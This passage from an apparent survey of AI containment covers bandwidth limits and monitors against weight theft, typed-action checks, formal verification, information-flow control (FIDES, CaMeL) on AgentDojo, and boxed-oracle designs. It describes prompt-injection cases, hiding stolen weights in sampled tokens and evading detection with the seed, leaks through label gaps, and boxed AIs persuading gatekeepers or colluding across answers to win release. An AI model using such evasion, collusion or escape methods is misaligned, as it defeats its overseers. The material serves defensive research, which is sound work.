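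Hiding the user's credentials would not have stopped the theft from Cowork either, because the attacker supplied their own credential. A proxy can prevent this by deleting any credential that arrives from the sandbox before adding the right one. The allowlist then restricts both the destination and the account, which is in effect what Anthropic's repair did for its own domain.

### Limits on outgoing volume

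Enforcing a limit on data volume requires knowing only the size of each request. Its main use is to protect model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Weights are very large. For a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each:

500,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

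If the network lets out 1 gigabyte a day, the copy takes

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per day = 1,000 days,

or about two years and nine months. A 40-character password takes up 40 bytes. At the same average rate it passes in about 3.5 thousandths of a second, and one day's allowance has room for 25 million of them.

The 1,000-day figure assumes that the thief wants an exact copy and that the limit applies to the data centre's total outgoing data. A rougher copy at half a byte per parameter would take 250 days. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a thief who has broken into 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had its own allowance of 1 gigabyte a day, the full terabyte would be out in under two and a half hours.

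Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks by speed. Some are too fast for people to stop, while others take days or weeks, which gives an incident team time to intervene. If a leak takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth stealing by the time the leak is complete.

### Anthropic's bandwidth limits since 2025

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of precautions called ASL-3. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including "preliminary" limits on the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold model weights. Security systems can use unusual traffic to detect a theft in progress and block it. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to remove the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the company's network.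 The announcement gave no figure for the limits. Anthropic also found that setting them required it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped its security staff detect and respond to intrusions.

The commitment had exceptions from the beginning. In its report on the new precautions, Anthropic reserved the right to change them, and it could turn them off for a model that proved not to need them. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic had also amended its safety policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

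In August 2026, Anthropic still listed bandwidth limits among ten controls on its model weights, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's 186-page report. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but the public version redacts the caveats and doesn't identify the six, so outsiders can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have gaps. Anthropic excludes state attackers who have chains of previously unknown software flaws, and states that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently withstand them. It also expects theft to become more attractive as developers close off easier ways to get at a model's abilities.

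In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of 19 October 2026, Anthropic promises protections at least as rigorous as those it had in February, though the methods may change. The company aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. Bandwidth limits don't appear in the published goals, but Anthropic has redacted parts of the page. Without a published limit, it is also hard for outsiders to check whether the protections remain as rigorous.

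Anthropic's plans for isolated networks have changed during the year. Its *Previous goals* records that in May, after early discussions, the company was sceptical that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future. It had done less work on the corresponding physical security.

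### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A volume limit has to allow all legitimate traffic, which is large for a company that sells a model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues use 1,000 gigabytes a day as an example. A thief who could use all of that traffic would be able to steal a 1-terabyte model in about one day. Sending raw weights would be easy to notice, but a thief who controls the server could hide them in answers that read normally. At each step a model usually has several plausible next tokens (words or parts of words, unrelated to session tokens), and the server picks one at random. The thief can use the stolen data to make some of those picks instead.

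Rinberg and colleagues' defence relies on the random choice of tokens being reproducible. A starting number, the seed, determines the picks, so a second, trusted server can rerun the same request with the same seed and compare the results. A difference is suspicious but not proof, because tiny rounding differences between machines sometimes change the pick when two tokens are almost tied. For one model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that their check leaves a thief less than 0.5% of the traffic. If the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes a day, the thief can take less than 5, so a theft that would have taken one day takes more than 200. They give the false alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another, a large difference for anyone who has to investigate the alarms.

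False alarms were a serious problem in later tests. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) turned the earlier method into a rule that raises an alarm at the first token it classes as dangerous. In series of 250 responses, the rule raised an alarm on at least 98% of the harmless series and missed every attack by a thief who didn't have the seed. The earlier paper hadn't specified how to combine results over time, so this tested one way of using its method. Even a false-alarm rate of one token in 10,000 would produce about seven alarms per series for one of the models, whose 250 responses came to roughly 70,000 tokens.

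Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead collect evidence across whole responses. They first measure how often harmless responses contain a mismatch that a near-tie doesn't easily explain, and take a cautious upper estimate *q* of that rate. The evidence starts at 1. After each response the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the response contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. Suppose *q* is 10% and λ is 5, the highest value the method would then permit. A suspicious response multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a clean one halves it. If 10% of harmless responses look suspicious, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so harmless traffic has no tendency to push the evidence up. The chance that it *ever* reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring continues. Allowing another 0.5%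 for a mistake in estimating *q* gives a total false-alarm risk of 1%. The full method averages seven such running scores, each with a different standard for what counts as a near-tie.

In tests on four models, this monitor raised no false alarms and caught every simulated thief without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 responses. A thief with the seed can restrict the changes to near-ties, where innocent mismatches also occur. Against such a thief, the monitor caught the faster leaks from two of the models but almost none from the other two within 250 responses. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that later requests and software resemble those used to estimate *q*, so a provider might have to repeat the calibration after an update.

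Anthropic, where Warr works, has built a related system. Its prototype checks that answers sent to customers come from a particular set of weights, and the company now digitally signs the model output moving through its internal systems. The signatures have caught one rare, harmless error. But Anthropic designed this work to detect attackers who alter a model, and such a check may not detect stolen data hidden in the choice of words. Rinberg and colleagues point out that some existing methods confirm only that a text is consistent with a model's calculations, not that the model's normal random sampling produced it.

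Even a very good monitor would leave small secrets exposed. In one of the undetected cases, the thief hid about 0.03 bits in each token. At that rate, copying the terabyte of weights would take about 270 trillion tokens, but the 250 responses in the test could have carried six 40-character passwords. Volume limits and output checks can therefore make stealing the weights too slow to be worthwhile, but they can't protect a password or stop a very short message from doing harm.

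## Checking each action and the data behind it

A checker has to examine the action itself, and sometimes the source of its data, to stop a report that contains a stolen password. How well it can do this depends largely on the form the agent's requests must take.

### Actions with a fixed form

A typed action is one that the agent picks from a fixed list of permitted actions, with arguments that a program can check. For the developer's task, the list could have four entries: read a file, write a file, send an email, and finish. The model proposes an action and fills in the arguments (a path, a recipient, some text), and ordinary code permits or refuses it. The code might refuse to write any file except the settings file, or to email anyone except the colleague. The decision depends only on the arguments and the rule, so nothing else the agent writes can change it.

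With four such actions, a reviewer can go through everything the agent can do. A shell offers only one action with one argument, but that argument can be any program. *Tether* (2026), which presents a policy engine for agents, shows the difference with two versions of one rule. The rule forbids the agent to upload a file that it has copied from a list of servers and not rewritten since. If the agent has typed actions for copying and writing files, the engine can follow each copy by name. If the agent has a general shell, each event is a line of text, and the rule only approximates what its author meant. The rule's author would also have to foresee every way a command can copy a file, such as compressing it or passing it through a short script.

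Besides blocking actions, a checkpoint can narrow them or send the agent feedback. The checkpoint in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) translates each tool call into a standard form that identifies the agent, the action, the resource and the fields of data involved. It can then narrow a database query or cap the number of results before passing the request on. It takes the agent's identity from the platform rather than the call, so an agent can't get a more lenient policy by claiming to be a different one. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) sends the agent an explanation when it blocks an action, so the agent can look for a permitted way to finish the job.

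Coding agents usually get a shell, because nobody can list in advance every program they will need. Typed actions suit work that repeats the same few operations. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) recommends them for agents near industrial control systems, where a rule can also set numeric bounds on each adjustment.

### A proof that covers every possible action

Tests of a checkpoint cover only the actions someone thought to try. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) instead propose proving that the software around the model obeys its policy whatever the model does. They write the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represent the AI as a procedure with no code inside. The procedure is specified only as returning an action of a permitted type, so the proof has to hold for every such action.

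Suppose the software is in state *s* when action *a* arrives. It emits an event *e*, which is an effect on the outside world, and moves to a new state *s′*. If it refuses the action, *e* is an event with no effect. The safety policy is a condition P(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) that every step has to meet. Moon and Varshney compare the software with a much simpler specification, which has its own states *u*, events *f* and safety condition Q(*u*, *a*, *f*, *u′*). With ~ for "corresponds to", the software *refines* the specification if three conditions hold:

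1. The starting states correspond: *u*₀ ~ *s*₀.
2. Whenever *u* ~ *s* and the software can step from *s* to *s′* on action *a* with event *e*, the specification can step from *u* to some *u′* on the same action with some event *f*, so that *u′* ~ *s′* and *f* ~ *e*.
3. For every such pair of steps, Q(*u*, *a*, *f*, *u′*) implies P(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*).

The soundness theorem also requires that the specification is safe by itself, meaning that Q holds at every step for every possible sequence of actions. Under these conditions, however the AI chooses its actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on,

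P(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) holds at every step *i*.

The software and the specification start in corresponding states, and each move of the software has a matching move in the specification with the same action. The matching move satisfies Q because the specification is safe for every sequence of actions. By the third condition, P then follows from Q. This argument does not depend on the AI's knowledge or aims, so a more capable model does not weaken it.

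The theorem is about events in a mathematical description, so it applies to the real world only if every outside effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and appears in the description as an event. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity and assume it without proving it. It is close to Anderson's requirement that the monitor must always be invoked. If the list of actions included a general shell, the theorem would guarantee only that the agent stays within what the shell permits.

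Effect exclusivity can easily fail. *ActPlane* (2026) notes that a check on tool calls covers the agent's request but not what the tool does once it runs, such as starting another program. Tools can also do things that their descriptions omit. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes a file as described but also reports the file's size to a usage log, which could be a leak if the file is confidential.

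Adam and colleagues would have a program analyse the tool's code in advance and list all its possible effects. But the path the agent will ask for isn't known at that stage, so the analysis would have to reject any tool that writes files. They therefore ask the tool's developer to wrap each effect in a small sandbox that checks the actual path when the tool runs. The analysis can confirm that every effect is wrapped. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the user also needs evidence that the server is running the analysed code. Otherwise, the sandbox and network controls around the tool have to contain it.

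### The test on PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied their method to PocketFlow, a very small framework in which a developer builds an agent as a graph of steps. They verified its main loop for an interface with four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent may read only files in its workspace, call only tools on an allowlist, and take only a limited number of steps.

Writing such specifications and proofs by hand takes so much work that few people do it, so Moon and Varshney had language models write them and used Dafny to check them. They tried this in four runs across two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before answering. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow, but producing the proofs took between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens per run.

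A language model that can see the code may write a specification that only describes what the code already does. To prevent this, the pipeline can hide the code from the step that writes the safety property. The pipeline also checks that the specification is valid Dafny and that a proof fails when its essential content is removed or a deliberate error is added.

One specification for the document workflow passed all these checks even though one of its properties restricted nothing. The workflow was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, but the specification template had a place for tool calls and none for documents. In the runs where the language model could see the code, it found nothing that matched the template's tool calls and left that record empty. The property "Every recorded tool call is on the allowlist" was then true because there were no recorded calls, and the specification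 didn't restrict which documents the workflow could read. When the pipeline hid the code, the language model used the tool-call record for documents, so the property did restrict them. Moon and Varshney propose an extra check that each property concerns something that can happen.

Another property requires each recorded file path to begin with the workspace's own path. A link inside the workspace can lead to a file outside it, so the property protects private files only if other code resolves such links first. The proof doesn't cover timing, simultaneous operations or hardware. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled Python program with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted ones.

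The rule about tools has a larger gap for the developer's purposes, because it checks which tool the agent calls but not what the agent sends with it. If the email tool is on the allowlist, the verified loop will let any email through.

### Labels that follow the data

Actions that are reasonable on their own can cause harm together. Adam and colleagues describe a case, which they observed with Claude 4.5 Haiku, where a user asks an agent to start a new project by copying a settings file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project. The settings file contains a private key, so publishing the project makes the key public. A rule about publishing can't prevent this leak without some record of where the file came from.

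Information-flow control keeps such a record. It labels data by origin or secrecy and decides from the labels where the data may go. FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses two labels. One is the set of people who may read the data, and the other is whether the data is trusted or untrusted. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label in each respect. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a note, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read an email, the permitted readers of a text based on both are

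{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

If either source is untrusted, so is the text.

Before a tool call, FIDES compares the labels with a policy. Its policies build on two rules:

- **Trust:** the agent may take a consequential action only if everything that influenced the action is trusted.
- **Readers:** data with permitted readers *S* may go to recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*, that is, if every recipient is a permitted reader.

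An ordinary agent does badly under these rules because everything it has read sits in one context, and nobody can say for certain which parts influenced the model's next output. A cautious system therefore has to give the output the combined label of everything in the context. Once the agent has read one untrusted email, all its later actions count as untrusted.

FIDES avoids this by keeping stricter data out of the planning model's context. When a tool returns an untrusted email, the planning model gets only a placeholder for the text. It can use the placeholder in a later tool call, and FIDES inserts the real text just before the call. If the task involves reading the text, a second, "quarantined" model with no tools reads it, and FIDES puts that model's answer in a placeholder too.

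Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the data. For example, a planner asked to check for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar has to know whether there is one. It can have the quarantined model answer yes or no and then read the answer, which lets in only one bit of untrusted information. A policy may allow actions based on such answers because they are too short to contain instructions, although an attacker could still choose the answer.

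### CaMeL, and what labels miss

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. Like FIDES, it draws on Willison's 2023 proposal for two models with different rights. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model writes the plan from the user's request alone, as a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts facts from untrusted material. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that examines the call and its labels and returns "allow" or "deny". Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a step.

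Because the whole plan exists before any action is taken, a checker can also examine it in advance. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and tests it against rules about order, such as "never disconnect a computer from the network without approval". If the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of how, and the model can repair the plan before making any tool calls. The diagram simplifies loops, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan.

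Labels can miss information that leaks through the agent's choices. Suppose a plan contains a public note with the word "rich", and replaces the word only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the replacement never runs, so CaMeL never marks the note as secret, and the plan may send it out. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found this gap and another in the loop that lets CaMeL try again after a failure. The label tracking doesn't cover that loop. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the rest. An attacker would have trouble exploiting the first gap through an email, because CaMeL's planning model doesn't read the email. That gap matters more if the planning model is the adversary.

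FIDES deliberately does not track such choices. Costa and colleagues argue that a stricter guarantee would in effect stop the agent from doing anything publicly visible after it reads a secret. Garby and colleagues instead built a small programming language in which every value has a label, and wrote a machine-checked proof that covers the harness itself. Their guarantee still allows a program to leak information through whether it finishes.

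### One email under three rules

Suppose the developer asks the agent to summarise today's emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails, from a stranger, contains a hidden instruction to send a private salary file to an outside address.

A plain network allowlist would permit traffic only to the mail server. The summary and the salary file would both go through that server, so if the model follows the instruction, the allowlist lets both out.

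A typed-action rule can check an email's recipient and attachments. For this task, a rule that permits only the manager's address and no attachments would stop the theft. But the developer may later want to send a file to a customer, so somebody has to write a new rule for each task or accept a looser one. A standing rule that permits emailing files to any customer would also let the salary file go to a customer.

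The data-flow rules don't have to be written for this task. Only the developer and her manager may read the salary file, so sending it to the outside address breaks the rule about readers. If the agent has read the stranger's email, sending the file also breaks the rule about trust. A policy that requires both rules to be met blocks the file if either is broken.

The rule about readers, if applied strictly, would block the summary that the developer asked for. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, so the manager is not permitted to read the stranger's email or a summary that draws on it. FIDES's standard policy for email makes an exception for a message that breaks this rule if only trusted material influenced the decision to send it. The exception applies here because the planner chose the manager's address at the developer's request, and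 the emails stayed behind placeholders. The quarantined model read the stranger's instruction but could not send anything. The manager gets the summary, though the stranger could still have spoiled it, for instance by getting the quarantined model to leave it blank.

That exception suits FIDES's threat model, which trusts the user and the planning model. A designer trying to contain an agent can't trust either. If the planner decided on its own to send out the salary file, the decision would count as trusted and the exception would allow it. The same would happen if the user had pasted in an instruction from a phishing email, as in Anthropic's exercise. To prevent both, the designer has to apply the rule about readers to the salary file without exception. FIDES has a policy that requires both rules, but in their experiments Costa and colleagues used it for only one of 27 tools, the one that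 adds people to a calendar event.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. Its attacks plant instructions in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with FIDES, using two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed with each model, without attacks.

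| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, policy checks only | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, no defence | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, policy checks only | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES with policy checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

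In the security test, 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended GPT-4o agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues examined them and didn't count them as real injections. In one kind of case, the benchmark counts an attack as successful when the agent attempts the call, even if the policy blocks it. With the policy checks off, 21 attacks succeeded despite the placeholders, because the planner could still read untrusted text and carry on.

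Costa and colleagues report that, with o1, FIDES completes 16% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policy checks. Averaged across the four settings, FIDES completed about 61% of tasks, compared with 84% for the agent with no defence. The labels were also better than most users could expect, because the experimenters marked a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but gives little evidence of how often a company would get them right.

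Later accounts disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks while "maintaining comparable task performance". *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL and found that it blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 but let a small share of the attacks succeed. Different settings may explain part of the disagreement. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed, so its completion figures are hard to interpret without knowing whether the checks were on.

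The agent that Garby and colleagues built completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without its checks, and 2 of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes another system, TACIT, which let one attack through, a fake review recommending hotel B. The agent booked hotel A, as the user had asked, but quoted the review, and the benchmark counted the attack as successful because the agent mentioned hotel B.

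The two designs also differ in how many tokens they use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts both to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and reports a token overhead of 1.88× for the CaMeL version and 29.6× for the FIDES version. The FIDES version calls the planner again at every step with the full history.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can disappear when agents work together, even if each of them uses CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

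The database agent and the coordinator handled the instruction as untrusted data, and their plans did not change. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats such requests as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the hidden instruction, and its plan included an extra email to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues had set no policies on data in this test. A rule about who may read the data would have helped only if the labels had stayed attached when the coordinator passed on the summary.

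The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached to the data. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks, though, and the Slack example shows that an attacker who targets the handover can succeed much more often.

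### The price in useful work

The most serious objection to these systems is that they stop agents from doing the work people want them for. Costa and colleagues reply that better models lose less performance. In the office workspace, for example, FIDES completed 64.5% of tasks with o1 and 59.0% with GPT-4o. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that the performance lost with multi-CaMeL tends to shrink as models improve, and is modest for the strongest. Many of the failures came from mistakes with placeholders, which stronger models make less often.

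Better models can't recover all of the loss. In about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent finds in the data, for example when the user asks it to read a file and follow the instructions in it. When FIDES refused, it was usually working as Costa and colleagues had designed it, since an honest bill and a forged one can both be untrusted files that ask for a payment. A company that wants an agent to pay bills has to decide which senders to trust, or have a person approve the payments.

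### Labels that spread to everything

Labels only become stricter as data mixes, so after enough steps almost everything may count as secret. Researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulation without any language model. Groups of agents worked through tasks of up to 20 connected tool calls, some of which introduced secret data. Once an agent had handled secret data, nothing could remove its secret label for the rest of the task.

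With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending all messages through a central coordinator instead of letting agents contact each other directly raised the share of calls with the secret label by about 5 percentage points. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents lowered the share, as did adding agents. But if every agent has a direct link to every other, 5 agents have 10 links to monitor and 20 agents have 190. Even the best layout didn't stop the label from spreading, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a controlled way to relax labels. Their simulated agents had no placeholders, so the problem should be milder in a system like FIDES.

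A more precise method would keep only the labels of data that influenced an output. Costa and colleagues mention earlier work that looks for the relevant part of the context and has the model answer again from that part alone. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flow into each tool call. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9%. Under a FIDES-style policy, none of 34 attack calls got through, but with so few trials the true rate of successful attack calls could be as high as about 8%. When a system estimates influence, its guarantee also depends on the quality of the estimates.

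### Who writes the rules

All these systems need someone to decide what is secret, whom to trust and which actions matter. Adam and colleagues assume that a policy already exists. Costa and colleagues show that the policy can be short, since three general policies covered all 27 tools they restricted on AgentDojo. Labels take more work. Some, such as the addresses on an email, are available automatically, but the experimenters also had to write code around the tools to attach the labels.

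Language models can help draft the rules. In CaMeLoT, a model turns the user's request into formal requirements, and ordinary code then rejects any that are malformed or refer to tools that don't exist. A sensible-looking rule that is too lenient will still get through, and PocketFlow's empty property shows that a formal check can pass a rule that restricts nothing. An organisation can limit the damage from such rules by setting the outer bounds itself. In *If Agents Were Angels*, the resource owner's policy sets the most that any agent may do, and the policy for a particular agent can only remove permissions.

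*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* acknowledges that some policies can't be worked out from the user's request without a language model, and that some legitimate arguments have to come from untrusted data. It proposes sending these cases to a person. The system should ask for approval when untrusted data has influenced an action, not only when the tool is dangerous. It should also cap the number and frequency of its requests at a fixed level, because people who see too many stop reading them. The person then judges questions that can't be settled with labels, such as whether the text of a report is true.

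## Limiting an isolated AI to narrow answers

A capable enough agent might also mislead the person who approves its reports, persuading them to approve something harmful or to relax the rules. Researchers who wrote about "boxed" AI in the 2010s made this their central problem. They assumed that people could completely isolate a machine far more intelligent than themselves, and concluded that much of the remaining danger lay in its answers. Some of their proposals restrict the answers, and others change what the system stands to gain from them.

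### From the sealed machine to the safe question

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered how people might safely study machines that could design still more intelligent ones, a process often called the singularity. He suggested creating them in a virtual world inside a computer, where they could act freely without directly affecting anything outside. Researchers could slow the simulation down if they disliked what they saw. Chalmers argued that the ideal, a leakproof virtual world, was impossible, or at least pointless, because the experiment is useless unless somebody observes it, and observing it lets information out. A very intelligent system that could communicate with its observers could also persuade them to release it, for instance by describing the diseases it would cure. Chalmers still thought the method worth using for early systems.

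In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) set out to formalise Chalmers's problem and proposed a protocol that relies on "safe questions". A safe question is one that a human could answer without the AI, given enough time, and the AI may choose only from a few fixed answers. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work, and each would take three years to test. The AI picks which one to test first. If it picks the wrong one, the cure arrives three years late, which could just as easily have happened without the AI. The answer is a single bit, so it has little room for a hidden message, and a panel of experts can review the question beforehand.

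This example limits the harm as well as the information, because either answer leads to something the scientist might have done anyway, though the AI can still guarantee the worse choice, which a coin toss would pick only half the time. It is also hard to think of many valuable questions that fit the definition, and every success would tempt the owners to allow slightly longer answers. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy considers secure long-term confinement unlikely and hopes mainly to give researchers more time.

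An AI system confined to answering questions is called an oracle, a name that LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviewed ways to control one, including physical isolation, restrictions on the questions, and goals that leave the system indifferent to certain events. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes oracles as strictly safer than AI systems with more freedom to act, but still "not particularly safe", because people can fall for traps and social engineering or come to depend on the answers. In informal role-plays, people playing a boxed AI have persuaded their human gatekeepers to release them surprisingly often.

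Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, consider a more practical situation, in which a team has built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, and needs to test it before anyone knows whether the test is safe. They regard multiple-choice output as an effective restriction, but one that gives up much of what the system could tell its users.

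### Rewarding an answer that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that an arbitrarily intelligent oracle is perfectly isolated, that it would get its highest reward by escaping, and that at least one possible answer would lead somebody to release it. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. The operators could remove the incentive to do so by switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer, but then it would also have no incentive to answer correctly.

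Their counterfactual oracle solves this with a kind of lottery:

1. Somebody asks for the value of a quantity *F*, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives a number *o*.
2. With a small probability, an erasure event *E* occurs and no person ever sees *o*. An automatic system waits until the real value of *F* is known and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.
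3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down at once with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.

The reward is

R = I_E · S(*F*, *o*),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a scoring rule that an honest best estimate maximises. One such rule is S = −(*F* − *o*)². If *m* is the mean of *F* in the cases with an erasure, and *v* is its variance, the expected reward is

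−P(*E*) · [*v* + (*m* − *o*)²].

Nobody reads *o* in those cases, so the oracle can't influence *m* or *v* through its answer. It does best by setting *o* = *m*, which gives the best forecast for a world in which nobody sees the forecast. The oracle has no special incentive to give an answer that would secure its release, because it gets no reward when a person reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, it was partly self-fulfilling: the profit became 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. Take a company that would have made 6. If the oracle publishes a forecast of 6, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for its accuracy after publication would do better to announce 10.5, because

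0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

That forecast would be exactly right, but only because the oracle had made it. The counterfactual oracle learned to answer 6. Its error fell to zero when its answer was erased but stayed above zero when the answer was published.

Publishing an answer can make it wrong, which is an advantage for some questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that turn out false because people acted on them. The paper also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so the operators never have to throw away a real answer. This variant suits a system with an explicit planner that its designers can edit, and an ordinary language model has no such planner.

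In the original design, an automatic system has to be able to score the answer to each question. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, the hospital has to test the treatment even when an erasure hides the answer, or the oracle has no reason to answer well. The operators also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might foresee this and would then forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

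The design depends on the oracle being motivated only by the reward, which training a language model with rewards does not guarantee. Because the answers can be of any length, an oracle with another aim could write anything to its readers. The isolation and shutdown are containment in the sense used here, but the protection against manipulation comes from the oracle's incentives and is closer to alignment.

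### A list fixed in advance

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, relies less on the oracle's motives. The operators write a list of permitted answers before they ask the question, and the oracle can choose only one of them. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no".

By the formula for Lampson's bill, a choice from 1,024 answers carries at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Suppose the list contains *N* companies, and the operators want to know whose shares will do best next week. They read the answer, act on it if they like, and wait. If the chosen company finishes in place *r*, the oracle's reward could be

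R = (*N* − *r*) / (*N* − 1),

which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst.

Each additional answer from the list of 1,024 adds 10 bits, so 32 answers can carry 320 bits, enough for a 40-character password at eight bits per character. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider operators who trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. The operators might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This works if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. But if they can only judge the halves together, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both oracles gain when the operators read it and release them.

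A single oracle could do the same over several questions if it cared about later rewards. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require each reward to depend only on the next answer. This removes the motive for spreading a message over many answers, but an oracle that pursued a longer plan despite its training could still use all 320 bits to send one.

The list's safety depends on how the operators write it. They could inspect every answer, which is feasible for ten answers but tedious for 1,024. Alternatively, they could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit anything shorter. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer no method for estimating this length, and they accept that caution may leave operators with a much shorter list than they want.

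People always read this oracle's answers, so self-fulfilling predictions become possible again. For example, naming a company may push up its share price. The best questions have right answers that would be the same if the oracle had stayed silent. Other questions need a fair comparison. To find out which research project deserves funding, the operators could fund both the oracle's choice and one picked at random, then reward the oracle for the difference in their results.

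### The room with one door

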